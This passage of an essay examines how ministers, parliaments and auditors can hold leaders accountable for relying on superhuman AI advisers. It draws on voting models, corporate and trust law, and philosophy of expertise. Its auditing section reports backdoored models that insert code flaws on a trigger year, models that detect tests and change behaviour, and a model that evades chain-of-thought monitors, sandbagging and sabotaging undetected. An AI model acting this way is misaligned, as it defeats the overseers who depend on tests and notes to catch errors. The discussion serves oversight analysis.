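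The bank minister could face the same pressure. Suppose that late on Saturday a foreign bank tells her in confidence that it is ready to buy the failing one. She cannot enter this into the AI adviser, which still recommends the guarantee. If the public will judge her only on whether other banks survived and how much the rescue cost, she can act on what she knows and refuse the guarantee. If MPs and newspapers will also see that she overruled a system with a far better record than hers, refusing will look incompetent, and she may sign an unnecessary guarantee.

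This is a reason to be careful about when to scrutinize a decision, but only a weak reason to keep it secret. Prat's result depends on a condition about the expert's private information, and *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that models of this type leave out effort. Where effort matters, people work harder when someone is watching. A government also could not hide a bank guarantee. Prat found, too, that information about actions and information about consequences complement each other. This suggests examining a decision most closely once its results are known, which the committee that questions the minister on Monday cannot do because it can see only the action.

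### Candidates who would all follow the same adviser

The calculation about careful and careless leaders works because the two kinds get good results at different rates. Suppose instead that every serious candidate would follow the same AI adviser, and that its advice brings good results 80% of the time whoever is in office. Of the 200 leaders, 160 get a good result, 80 of each kind. A voter who began 50% confident that her leader was careful is still 50% confident, however many good or bad results she sees. She may learn something about the adviser from the results, but they cannot help her choose between the candidates, so elections no longer select for careful leaders.

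In practice, leaders would differ slightly, because some would give the adviser better information, ask it better questions or carry out its recommendations more competently. But if careful leaders got good results 82% of the time and careless ones 80%, the voter would need roughly 1,700 typical results to be 90% sure which kind she had. Defenders can fairly answer that the choice would then hardly matter, since the wrong leader would produce only two fewer good results in every hundred. That is reassuring while the advice stays good, but if the advice deteriorated, results would get worse under every candidate and a change of government would not help.

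The sanctioning model survives better, because Barro and Ferejohn assumed identical candidates from the start. In Ferejohn's model the threat of removal makes an incumbent work harder, but it would mainly encourage a leader with a superhuman adviser to follow the advice. That incentive has some value. A minister tempted to rescue a bank because its directors fund her party would hesitate if departing from the advice usually ended badly. If voters looked only at results, she would still gain by departing from the advice in the rare case where she knew better.

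But the threat falls on the minister, not the adviser. It also gives the minister a reason to favour results that voters can see by election day. Economists before Ferejohn had worried that incumbents would manipulate the economy in election years to impress short-sighted voters, though he cites later work suggesting that this may fail if voters understand the economic constraints. A minister who asked a superhuman adviser for good figures by polling day would probably get them, and voters would find it harder to notice what had been put off until afterwards.

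The best reply to the objection is that candidates could still give the adviser different goals, such as putting depositors or taxpayers first, and voters can detect goals much faster than skill. If the depositors' candidate would guarantee 80% of failing banks and the taxpayers' candidate 20%, a voter who is 50% sure that the minister puts depositors first becomes 80% sure after a single guarantee. Campaign statements would also matter again, because Ferejohn ignored them on the grounds that all politicians wanted the same things.

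This makes selection possible again, but voters who choose this way are judging aims and decisions, not results alone. It also brings back Prat's problem, since a minister who wants to look careful with public money may refuse a guarantee that she has good reason to think necessary. The two ministers will also sometimes act alike. If the adviser forecasts a panic that would cost taxpayers more than the guarantee, both will sign. If that happens often enough for the taxpayers' candidate to guarantee 60% of failing banks, seeing one guarantee makes the voter only 57% sure that the minister is not that candidate.

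Disagreement about goals also weakens the threat of removal, which in Ferejohn's model depends on voters judging performance by a common measure. He expected trouble wherever voters' preferences are so diverse that every policy would lose a majority vote to some alternative. A simple choice between depositors and taxpayers might avoid this problem, but dividing up a whole national budget would not. In that case the incumbent could go back to looking for the majority that takes the least to satisfy.

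## The view that leaders should answer for choosing and vetting their advisers

When every candidate would follow the same AI adviser, results reveal little about the person in office. But someone in government still chose that adviser, set its goals and monitored it, or failed to. On another view, a leader who cannot judge the advice should answer for those decisions rather than for the results. She deserves blame for choosing an adviser carelessly even if its advice turns out well, but not for bad advice if she chose, instructed and monitored the adviser with care. This idea has a long history in political writing, and courts already apply a version of it to company directors and trustees.

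### Machiavelli on ministers and flatterers

Machiavelli observed in *The Prince*, written around 1513, that people first judge a ruler's intelligence by the men around him. His example is Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, whom people thought clever for choosing Antonio da Venafro as his minister. Petrucci did not need to think of good policies himself, so long as he could tell Venafro's good ones from his bad ones.

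A finance minister with a superhuman adviser cannot do this with a bank forecast. But Machiavelli's second test needs no knowledge of policy. He wrote that a minister who thinks more of his own interests than of the prince's will never be a good one, and that a prince who finds a loyal minister should keep him loyal with money and honours. An AI adviser has no use for either, but the company that built it does, so the finance minister would have to look at the company's interests.

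In his chapter on flatterers, Machiavelli argued that a prince needs frank advice to avoid hearing only flattery, but loses respect if everyone may give it. He recommended choosing a few wise men and letting only them speak freely, on the subjects the prince raises. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently, show anger if he learns that someone has hidden the truth, and then decide for himself. Machiavelli's counterexample was the Emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody but dropped his plans as soon as his courtiers objected, so no one could rely on his decisions.

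Machiavelli thought it an infallible rule that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised. He allowed one exception, for a prince who happens to hand all his affairs to a single very able man. Such a prince might be well governed, but not for long, because the able man would soon take the state from him. If the rule holds for AI advisers, vetting by a minister who cannot judge the advice is of little use, and her realistic choice is between bad advice and handing over her affairs. But the danger in the exception comes from the adviser's ambition, so a government that relied on an AI adviser without ambitions might stay well governed for much longer, though the minister would do little of the governing.

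### Legal rules for people who rely on experts

Company directors regularly use other people's money to make decisions on matters they do not fully understand. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists some of the experts they depend on, including accountants, lawyers, pay consultants and rating agencies. Many large American companies register in Delaware, where subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* protects directors who rely on an outside expert in good faith. Directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care. They do not have to understand the expert's reasoning. The rule refers to a "person", so a court would have to decide whether an AI system could count as the expert. Directors could probably rely on a report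 that a company officer wrote from the system's output, because the same subsection covers reports by officers.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known limit on this protection. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, suggested to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker that he buy the company at $55 a share. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had based the price on what a buyer could borrow and repay, rather than on what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening. The directors met on Saturday, listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes, saw no documents on the deal and approved it after about two hours. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though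 neither he nor any other director had read it.

The Supreme Court of Delaware found the directors grossly negligent. It held that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a few questions would have shown the directors how little basis there was for the price. It judged them on what they could have learned that Saturday and did not count what they learned later. The $17 premium over the market price did not change its conclusion. The court did not require an outside valuation, and it noted that there had been no emergency. The finance minister did face an emergency, which would excuse some haste over the weekend but not her choice of adviser, which she had months to make.

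Trust law divides the trustee's duties more finely. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute whose section 807 appears in the West Virginia Code as *§44D-8-807. Delegation by trustee*. A trustee who delegates must take care in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the work, and periodically reviewing the agent's performance. A trustee who does all this is not liable for what the agent does. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Sec. 807. Delegation by trustee* has a stricter general rule, that trustees must not delegate acts of judgement and discretion, but allows the same exception.

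The most detailed test comes from *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a case in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Edward Shay ran a company called Pacific Architects and Engineers and wanted to buy back the 40% owned by an employees' share plan. He and two of his executives were also the plan's fiduciaries, which meant they had to manage it in the employees' interest. The accounting firm Arthur Young valued the shares at $14.40 each, although the company's net assets came to more than $83 a share. The fiduciaries had agreed to accept the firm's figure before they saw it, and they completed the sale a day after receiving it.

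Arthur Young had reached $14.40 by applying three successive discounts. It had raised one of them from 40% to 60% since its previous valuation without explaining why, and it had used the same worry about Japanese property prices to justify all three. The Ninth Circuit held that fiduciaries must investigate an expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified. They need not become valuation experts, but they must make an honest effort to read the report and question whatever does not make sense. If doubts remain, they should have a second firm review it. One judge dissented on the ground that people hire experts because they cannot do the work themselves.

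### A test for the finance minister

These rules translate into questions that a committee could put to the minister who guaranteed the deposits:

1. Did her officials test the adviser, before any crisis, on bank failures whose outcomes they knew and it did not? A model trained on financial history has read how the collapse of Lehman Brothers ended, so good answers about Lehman prove little. Officials would need failures from after its training data ended, or unpublished cases from the regulator's files.
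2. Did the developer stand to gain from the advice? When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, many of the depositors above the insurance limit were technology companies. An AI developer with money in the failing bank would benefit from a guarantee.
3. What did the government tell the adviser to aim for, and did a minister approve the balance between depositors and taxpayers?
4. Did the adviser have full and current information, including Saturday's withdrawals?
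5. Did anyone question the recommendation, ask why it differed from earlier ones, and take remaining doubts to someone else?
6. Who reviews the adviser's track record, how often, and who has the power to stop using it?

A minister with good answers has done roughly what trust law would require of her. This view would not blame her even if the guarantee cost billions and turned out to be unnecessary, but it would blame a minister without good answers even if every other bank survived. Under this test, she can justify her conduct in her own words and MPs can judge it without understanding the forecast, which was not possible on the Monday after the guarantee. But this justifies only her reliance on the adviser, and the committee may still want to know whether the guarantee was right.

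In trust law, the agent also owes the trust a duty of care under section 807 and submits to the state's courts, so beneficiaries may have someone to sue when the trustee is not liable. But an AI adviser cannot owe anyone a duty. Unless the government's contract places one on the developer, a careful minister who follows a bad recommendation could leave taxpayers with a large bill and nobody to hold to account.

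### Whether a novice can choose between experts

The legal tests assume that people can judge an expert without sharing the expertise, but philosophers disagree about how far they can. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) uses the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment that no single physicist could have carried out alone. Even the authors had to take much of it on trust. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In a later paper, he argued that this trust, which he called blind, rests on the expert's character as well as competence.

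Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have good reasons to think they are sound. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert makes, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Australian parliamentary library's *Expertise and public policy* turns much the same list into questions for policy makers. It describes this as social expertise, which people use to decide whom to believe when they cannot judge the claims themselves.

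An AI adviser makes some of this evidence less useful. Goldman thought that a novice could learn something from a debate in which one expert rebuts every point and the other cannot, even if she could not assess the rebuttals. He also warned that a polished performance can mislead, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they are copying one another, as a guru's followers do. Qualified assessors are also scarce, because governments test advanced models mainly for dangerous capabilities.

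Track records remain the most promising kind of evidence. Goldman pointed out that a claim only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Most people cannot predict a solar eclipse, for example, but they can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Nobody can check the bank forecast this way once the minister has given the guarantee, but officials could ask the adviser for predictions that do not depend on her decision, such as how much customers will withdraw by Saturday night. A series of accurate predictions would give her some reason to trust the adviser's other forecasts.

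Other philosophers doubt that any of this helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that judging the experts is more promising than judging the issue, but doubts that it reliably gives a novice a better justified opinion. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers cases where any of the experts may have interests that conflict with the novice's and she cannot tell which do. He suspects that this is the normal situation. The minister is certainly in it, since companies with large commercial stakes in government policy build the systems she could choose from.

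### Blame for not finding out

A minister accused of relying on bad advice will usually say that she did not know it was bad. Philosophers have written about when ignorance excuses people and when they are to blame for it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths if the ship sinks, and just as guilty if it arrives safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. By the same reasoning, a minister who never vetted her adviser is as much to blame when the policy works as when it fails.

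Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) distinguishes an earlier failure to learn from the harm that follows. A doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not kept up with the medical journals that described the danger. He does nothing at the bedside that he believes is wrong, so any fault lies in his failure to read the journals. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the blindness or only for the neglect. Similarly, the minister might answer for the cost of the guarantee or only for careless vetting. It also matters whether careful vetting would have changed anything. If every available adviser would have recommended the guarantee, her carelessness cost taxpayers nothing. In the Trans Union case the court could say what the directors would have learned by asking, but perhaps nobody could say what a minister would have learned by vetting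 a superhuman adviser more carefully.

Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), set a much higher bar. He argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they knowingly did wrong, and that we can rarely be confident that it does. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people are also to blame if their ignorance results from laziness or arrogance and we could reasonably have expected them to do better. FitzPatrick's standard seems closer to how politics works, since people don't usually excuse a minister for missing a problem out of complacency.

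Institutions can also make Rosen's standard easier to meet by ensuring that ministers hear about the problem. In Britain, a department's most senior civil servant can object to a spending plan as poor value for money and ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. The government normally publishes these directions. A similar rule could require officials to object in writing if nobody had tested an adviser on the kind of question it was about to answer. A minister who overrode the objection could not later claim ignorance.

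### Four objections

The first objection, which the dissenting judge in the share-plan case put well, is that ministers who must make certain that advice deserves their trust may need the expertise they were trying to borrow. Rost extends this argument to superhuman systems. Judging an adviser by results requires good measures of those results, and the adviser may be the only one able to tell whether the measures capture what people care about. It could also learn to do well on the measures without achieving what people care about.

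Part of the reply is that spotting much of the carelessness in the two American cases took no expertise. Anyone could have asked why a discount had risen from 40% to 60% in six months. Officials can also test advisers on questions with known answers, even if they could not work out those answers themselves, much as an examiner can use an eye chart to test people with better sight. Such vetting can catch careless errors and obvious incompetence, but it would not detect an adviser that is excellent on ordinary cases and wrong on rare ones such as bank panics.

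A second objection is that choosing carefully does little good when a few companies supply every adviser. Before 2008, investors relied on a small number of rating agencies to judge mortgage securities that were too complicated for most of them to assess. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. An investor vetting Moody's would have found a long record and wide acceptance, and choosing another large agency would not have helped much.

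Second opinions are also less valuable when advisers are similar. Suppose two AI advisers each pick the better of two options nine times in ten, and the minister has no view of her own. If both recommend the guarantee and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 99% chance that they are right. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance is still 90%. If the second repeats the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, it is about 94%. It would be unfair to blame a minister for a market she did not create, but she can answer for how far she let her department depend on one supplier and for whether anyone investigated how similar the alternatives were.

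Leaders may also choose an adviser that agrees with them. In the share-plan case, one of Shay's executives, Richard Smith, discussed the discounts with valuation firms before hiring one, and at least one firm balked at his conditions. The Ninth Circuit warned that anyone determined to profit can sway a valuation by choosing the expert or limiting what the expert is told. AI makes this easier because a minister need not change advisers. Suppose an AI adviser would support the guarantee in response to only one in five ways of wording the question. If each attempt were independent, a minister who tried ten wordings would have an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable answer. She could then show the committee a genuine recommendation from a well-vetted adviser. The vetting test would detect this only if officials kept every exchange and the committee could see them all.

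The last objection is that a duty of care turns into a checklist, and the history of Delaware law gives it some support. Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, treats the Trans Union case as the first of three decisions that, within eighteen months, weakened the courts' presumption that directors had made an informed decision in good faith. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Trans Union case is the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no personal interest in a deal pay damages for carelessness. The legislature soon let companies waive such damages, and a court would be unlikely to impose them on the same facts today. The State of Delaware says that its courts intervene only when directors depart drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do.

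Boards routinely bought a "fairness opinion" from an investment bank before selling a company, although the court had said that the law did not require one. In 2006 the same court cleared Disney's directors over a severance package of about $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had been the company's president for 14 months, even though the directors' conduct fell short of best practice. Courts could weaken the duty further by applying the same presumption to the choice of expert. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge had taken up that question, according to the National Law Review's *Does California Require "Reasonable Care" In A Board's Selection Of An Expert?* (2023).

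Parliaments are freer than courts to resist this. MPs can criticise a minister without finding gross negligence, and they can keep asking questions after she has produced the right documents. The share-plan judgment is a better model for them than the later Delaware cases, because the judges read the valuation themselves and asked what a careful reader would have noticed. But a committee that lacks time or staff will be tempted to accept a completed form, and ministers who know this will make sure the form is complete.

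### What a parliament could examine

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials who review an AI system's outputs act too late, because the people who designed and authorised it have already settled its objectives and trade-offs. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how to weigh fairness against efficiency. He proposes that legislatures set basic limits, agencies turn them into rules for each use, and suppliers show that their systems comply before winning a contract. Santoro writes mainly about systems that run city services continuously, but his point also applies to the bank adviser, since the weight it gives to public money is a political choice that someone made, or neglected to make, before the bank failed.

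Procurement is the natural place for a committee to start, and MPs need not wait for a crisis to ask about it. They could ask which systems the department considered, why it rejected the others, which contract terms cover errors, and whether the supplier can change the model without telling the government. If the minister inherited the adviser from a previous government, she can still answer for keeping it. Suppliers will claim commercial secrecy over some of this, and the committee could hear that part in private.

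MPs could also read the standing instructions given to the model, which are usually in ordinary language. They would not need a technical explanation to understand an instruction to avoid recommendations that would embarrass the government. Test results would be harder to interpret, but MPs could ask who wrote the questions, whether the model could have seen the answers in training, and what officials did about the failures. They could hire a specialist to help, as House of Commons committees already do. MPs could learn more from technical audits, though they would then be relying on the auditors.

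The recommendations the minister rejected may be the most revealing record. Suppose the adviser makes 40 recommendations in a year, half of which suit her party, and she follows all 20 of those and two of the others. If the committee looks only at the 22 she followed, it sees that a system with an excellent record supported every decision. The full list shows that she rejected 18 of the 20 she did not like. She may have had good reasons each time, and the committee can judge her reasons, unlike the adviser's. Prat's model is a reason to publish the list only after the results of those decisions are known.

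## The view that institutions can make the advice checkable

A list of the recommendations a minister rejected would show a committee how she used her adviser, but not whether the advice was good. Some writers think institutions could test the advice itself, even if no official could have produced it. One of them, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues in UNU's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that if AI is powerful enough to make consequential decisions, it is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. He also wants regulators to have the skills to audit how a system reaches its decisions, because he thinks judging the outcomes is no longer enough.

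MPs and voters could leave the checking to auditors. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes an indirect kind of public accountability, in which a public body opens its systems to auditors who act on the public's behalf. The paper analyses 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector. Some described processes that amounted to auditing, but Loi and Spielkamp thought the debate needed more clarity about the auditors' entitlement and the purpose of an audit.

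### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while. Anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication, whether it came from a professor, a computer or a lucky guess.

A good procedure can extend this to things the judge cannot see at all. Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not as she chooses, and shows them again, and he tells her whether she swapped them. She can check his answer because she knows what she did. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers give her very good evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

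Mathematics has the best working example. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. The theorem and every step towards it are written in Lean, and a small program tests whether each step follows logically from the earlier ones. An author can temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", so a reader can search for that word to find what is missing. OpenAI had released solutions to ten older problems in August, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of them contained a "sorry".

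A checker like this makes the model's reliability almost irrelevant. OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it presumably failed on most of them. A minister would be foolish to follow an adviser that failed that often, but mathematicians can ignore the failures and keep the proofs that pass. The checker also makes it easier for people to take responsibility. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had generated the arguments in the August proofs, while its staff had helped write them in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The staff could reasonably do so because they had a way to check the proofs.

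Lean does not check everything. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Not every October manuscript has a Lean version, and OpenAI says some of those without one could contain errors. A valid proof also does not show how it was produced. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it did not release the prompts, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until they could replicate the results.

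### Why a bank guarantee has no such checker

To check the bank recommendation in the same way, the minister's officials would first have to write down the statement they wanted proved. People could reasonably dispute every part of a statement like "Guaranteeing the deposits is better than refusing."

Unlike a proof, which starts from axioms that everyone accepts, a forecast starts from estimates. On the night of 29 September 2008, Ireland's government decided to guarantee about €440 billion of its banks' liabilities, believing that the banks were solvent and only short of cash. Some of them turned out to be insolvent, and the state eventually put about €64 billion into the banking system. Even flawless reasoning from the figures available that night would have led to a conclusion based on the same mistake.

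Judging whether the guarantee was "better" also involves a political choice between depositors and taxpayers, and a comparison with a refusal that never happened. In 2010 Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, concluded that the country had needed an extensive guarantee but that this one covered too much. Other economists think the government should not have given one.

However, officials sometimes only need to know whether a forecast could be wrong enough to change the decision. Suppose everyone accepts that a guarantee would cost taxpayers €2 billion on average, that a panic would cost €20 billion, and that the guarantee would certainly prevent one. The guarantee is then worthwhile if the chance of a panic is above 10%. If the adviser puts the chance at 60%, that estimate could be far too high and the minister should still sign. If the adviser puts it at 12%, a small overestimate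 could reverse the decision. Officials can do this arithmetic without understanding the forecast, though someone, perhaps an independent scoring body, would have to vouch for the two cost figures.

### What auditors could inspect

Auditors who don't know the right recommendation can still test whether an AI adviser changes its recommendation for a bad reason. Suppose they invent 100 bank failures in which the adviser's developer has money in the failed bank, and 100 otherwise similar failures in which it has none. If the adviser recommends a guarantee in 70 of the cases where its developer would benefit and in 50 of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Auditors could test for political slant the same way, by changing which party was in government.

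Tests like these are less likely to find instructions that someone has deliberately hidden. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which their accuracy approached 80%, and reports that models adjust their behaviour accordingly. Even an auditor with full access to such a model's parameters and training records might be unable to predict how it would behave in real use. A finance ministry could make tests harder to recognise by mixing them into its ordinary questions, but it could not easily imitate the conditions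 of a real bank failure.

Auditors might also read the model's reasoning. Many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the notes mentioned the developer's deposits, an auditor would know to look further. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its notes and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers pushed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. Gizmodo also quotes OpenAI's technical documentation as finding that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its notes disproportionately.

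This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of Astra concealing its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the notes, and The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as writing that such monitoring "has no good substitute now". For a finance ministry, the most likely problem is thin notes rather than sabotage. If a model writes less when told that someone is reading, its notes will be thinnest on the decisions that a committee most wants to examine.

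Auditing the process has a different weakness, because institutions tend to count a human signature as a check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a loan-management AI that proposes freezing customers' accounts and a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. Such a reviewer is what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it. On this account the organisation is still responsible, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight failed. An auditor at the finance ministry could ask how many recommendations each official reviewed in a day and how many they sent back.

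Finally, officials could verify individual claims. Suppose the forecast rests on 200 factual claims and they have time to check 20 at random before Sunday night. If 10 of the 200 are wrong, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to one in ten, even though the whole forecast may depend on that claim. Lean avoids this problem by checking every step. Officials would do better to change each claim in turn, rerun the forecast to see which claims matter most, and check those. They could do this only if the ministry had access to the forecasting model and not just its answer.

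### What the new verifiers certify

California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both laws cover audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

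AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029 anyone who conducts these audits in California must be on a state register. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and may not take on work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. Registration shows that an auditor has accepted these rules, but it does not certify any AI system.

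SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer that chooses to hire one can cite the audit if someone sues over harm its model caused, though the court does not have to treat the audit as conclusive. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state write minimum standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August amendments that removed both. Newsom has since told officials to report on whether stronger measures would be feasible and effective, including verifiers placed inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch".

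If the minister's adviser came from a company with a clean Californian audit, the committee would know that the company had the controls state law requires, but not whether the adviser could forecast a bank panic.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models but does not declare any of them safe. Rost points out that ministers created it without legislation and that it cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell parliament. The institute's remit also leaves out bias, so testing whether a minister's AI adviser is politically slanted would probably fall outside it.

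The US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to being an institution that certifies an AI system's advice. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Software that marks a possible tumour on a scan advises a doctor, and the agency requires evidence that it is safe and effective. Regulators can judge the software because doctors see thousands of similar scans, and a biopsy can show whether the tumour was there. A finance ministry judging advice on bank panics has far fewer similar cases and no comparable test of whether the advice was right.

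Governments could still adopt part of the FDA's system for AI advisers. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance which changes it may make to a device, and any other change needs a new review. A finance ministry could put the same condition in its contract with the developer, so that the adviser in use during a bank failure would be the one its officials had tested.

National audit offices already examine software that governments use. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit looked at nine algorithms in Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. It checked how the bodies managed the algorithms, including privacy and data quality. The algorithms mostly handled routine work rather than advising ministers. An audit office could extend this work to an AI adviser without new powers over the developer, because it would be auditing the department using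 the adviser.

Governments could also get a second opinion from a rival developer or from a public model, such as Apertus, an open model that two Swiss federal universities and the country's supercomputing centre released in 2025. A public model would remove the developer's commercial interest and, though probably weaker than the best private systems, might still help. If the adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100, the public model is right in 70, and their mistakes are independent, they would disagree in 34 cases, including 7 of the adviser's 10 mistakes. Officials could concentrate on those 34 cases, though they would still have to recognise the mistakes. Some researchers hope that having rival systems argue before officials would help with that.

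### Whether the checker needs a checker

The main objection to this view is Rost's point that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee. He compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the often-proposed nuclear model. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the engineers they inspect, but nobody can count an AI system's abilities that way. A court or legislature could order disclosure when a system's workings are merely secret, as with the COMPAS sentencing tool, but Rost argues that disclosure is not enough when a system can respond to the inspection. He also thinks Goldman's kinds of evidence for choosing between experts stop working, because they rely on a community of comparable experts, which the most advanced AI systems do not have.

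If he is right, using one AI system to check another may only move the trust from the adviser to the checker, because a minister who cannot assess the adviser cannot assess an equally capable checker either. Rost himself leaves open whether several AI systems could oversee one another, and in his earlier paper he suggested that any workable form of AI authority would need them to. He acknowledges that he rated all six arrangements himself. He also acknowledges that the most capable systems tended to have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he cannot tell whether the systems' capability or the weak institutions explain the problems he found.

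Shifting trust from the adviser to a checker can still be worthwhile. A mathematician who accepts a proof that Lean has checked is trusting the checking program, but that program is small and does one thing, and people have spent years trying to break it. An AI checker would be much harder to examine than Lean, but officials could still test it. They could plant errors in old forecasts, such as listing the same bank twice, and see how many of them the checker found. But people can only plant mistakes they can think of, and a superhuman adviser may make other kinds.

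Extra checkers help only if they miss different errors. Suppose each AI checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, three checkers together would miss one error in a thousand. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that every such system overlooks, perhaps because developers trained them on much the same text, three checkers would still miss about 5%, and so would a hundred. A department that already had two AI checkers would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as an auditor reading the adviser's instructions, than from a third AI model.

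The objection therefore applies most to the question the committee most wants answered, which is whether this particular recommendation was right. It matters less for deciding whether to keep using an adviser. Rost himself notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. Similarly, a minister could suspend an adviser that failed a slant test without knowing why it failed.

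Rost suspects that disclosure fails because a system adapts to inspection, not because it is highly capable. If so, auditors could still check a very powerful climate model, but not a less capable system that responded strategically. Nobody has tested this. A finance ministry that wanted to act on Rost's idea could run its forecasts on a program that only makes forecasts, and rerun them under different assumptions in front of a committee. It would then need to find out whether such a program could forecast a panic as well as a general AI adviser.

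## The dispute over whether people should keep the decisions at all

Suppose the finance ministry tests its AI adviser for years on forecasts that anyone can verify, auditors find no slant, and the adviser proves right far more often than the minister. If it chooses correctly nine times in ten and she does so six times in ten, as in the earlier figures, she would make about 30 more mistakes in every hundred decisions by relying on her own judgement. MPs might then ask why she still makes the decisions.

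Some writers think authority should pass to AI once it demonstrably makes better decisions than people, because refusing would lead to more deaths. Others think political decisions must stay with people even when people decide worse. Many on both sides doubt that a middle arrangement, in which AI advises and ministers decide in name, could last long.

That middle position has defenders. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes that politicians take advice from AI systems while auditors use separate AI tools to watch the politicians. The essay accepts that people might defer too much to such tools, and relies on clear communication about their limitations to prevent this. That would help if the tools were mediocre, but honest information about a superhuman adviser would give people more reason to defer to it. One reader also pointed out that policymakers need thousands of bureaucrats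 to inform them and carry out their policies, and that this dependence probably stops some terrible ideas. If AI systems did that work instead, the check would be lost.

### The argument that refusing would cost lives

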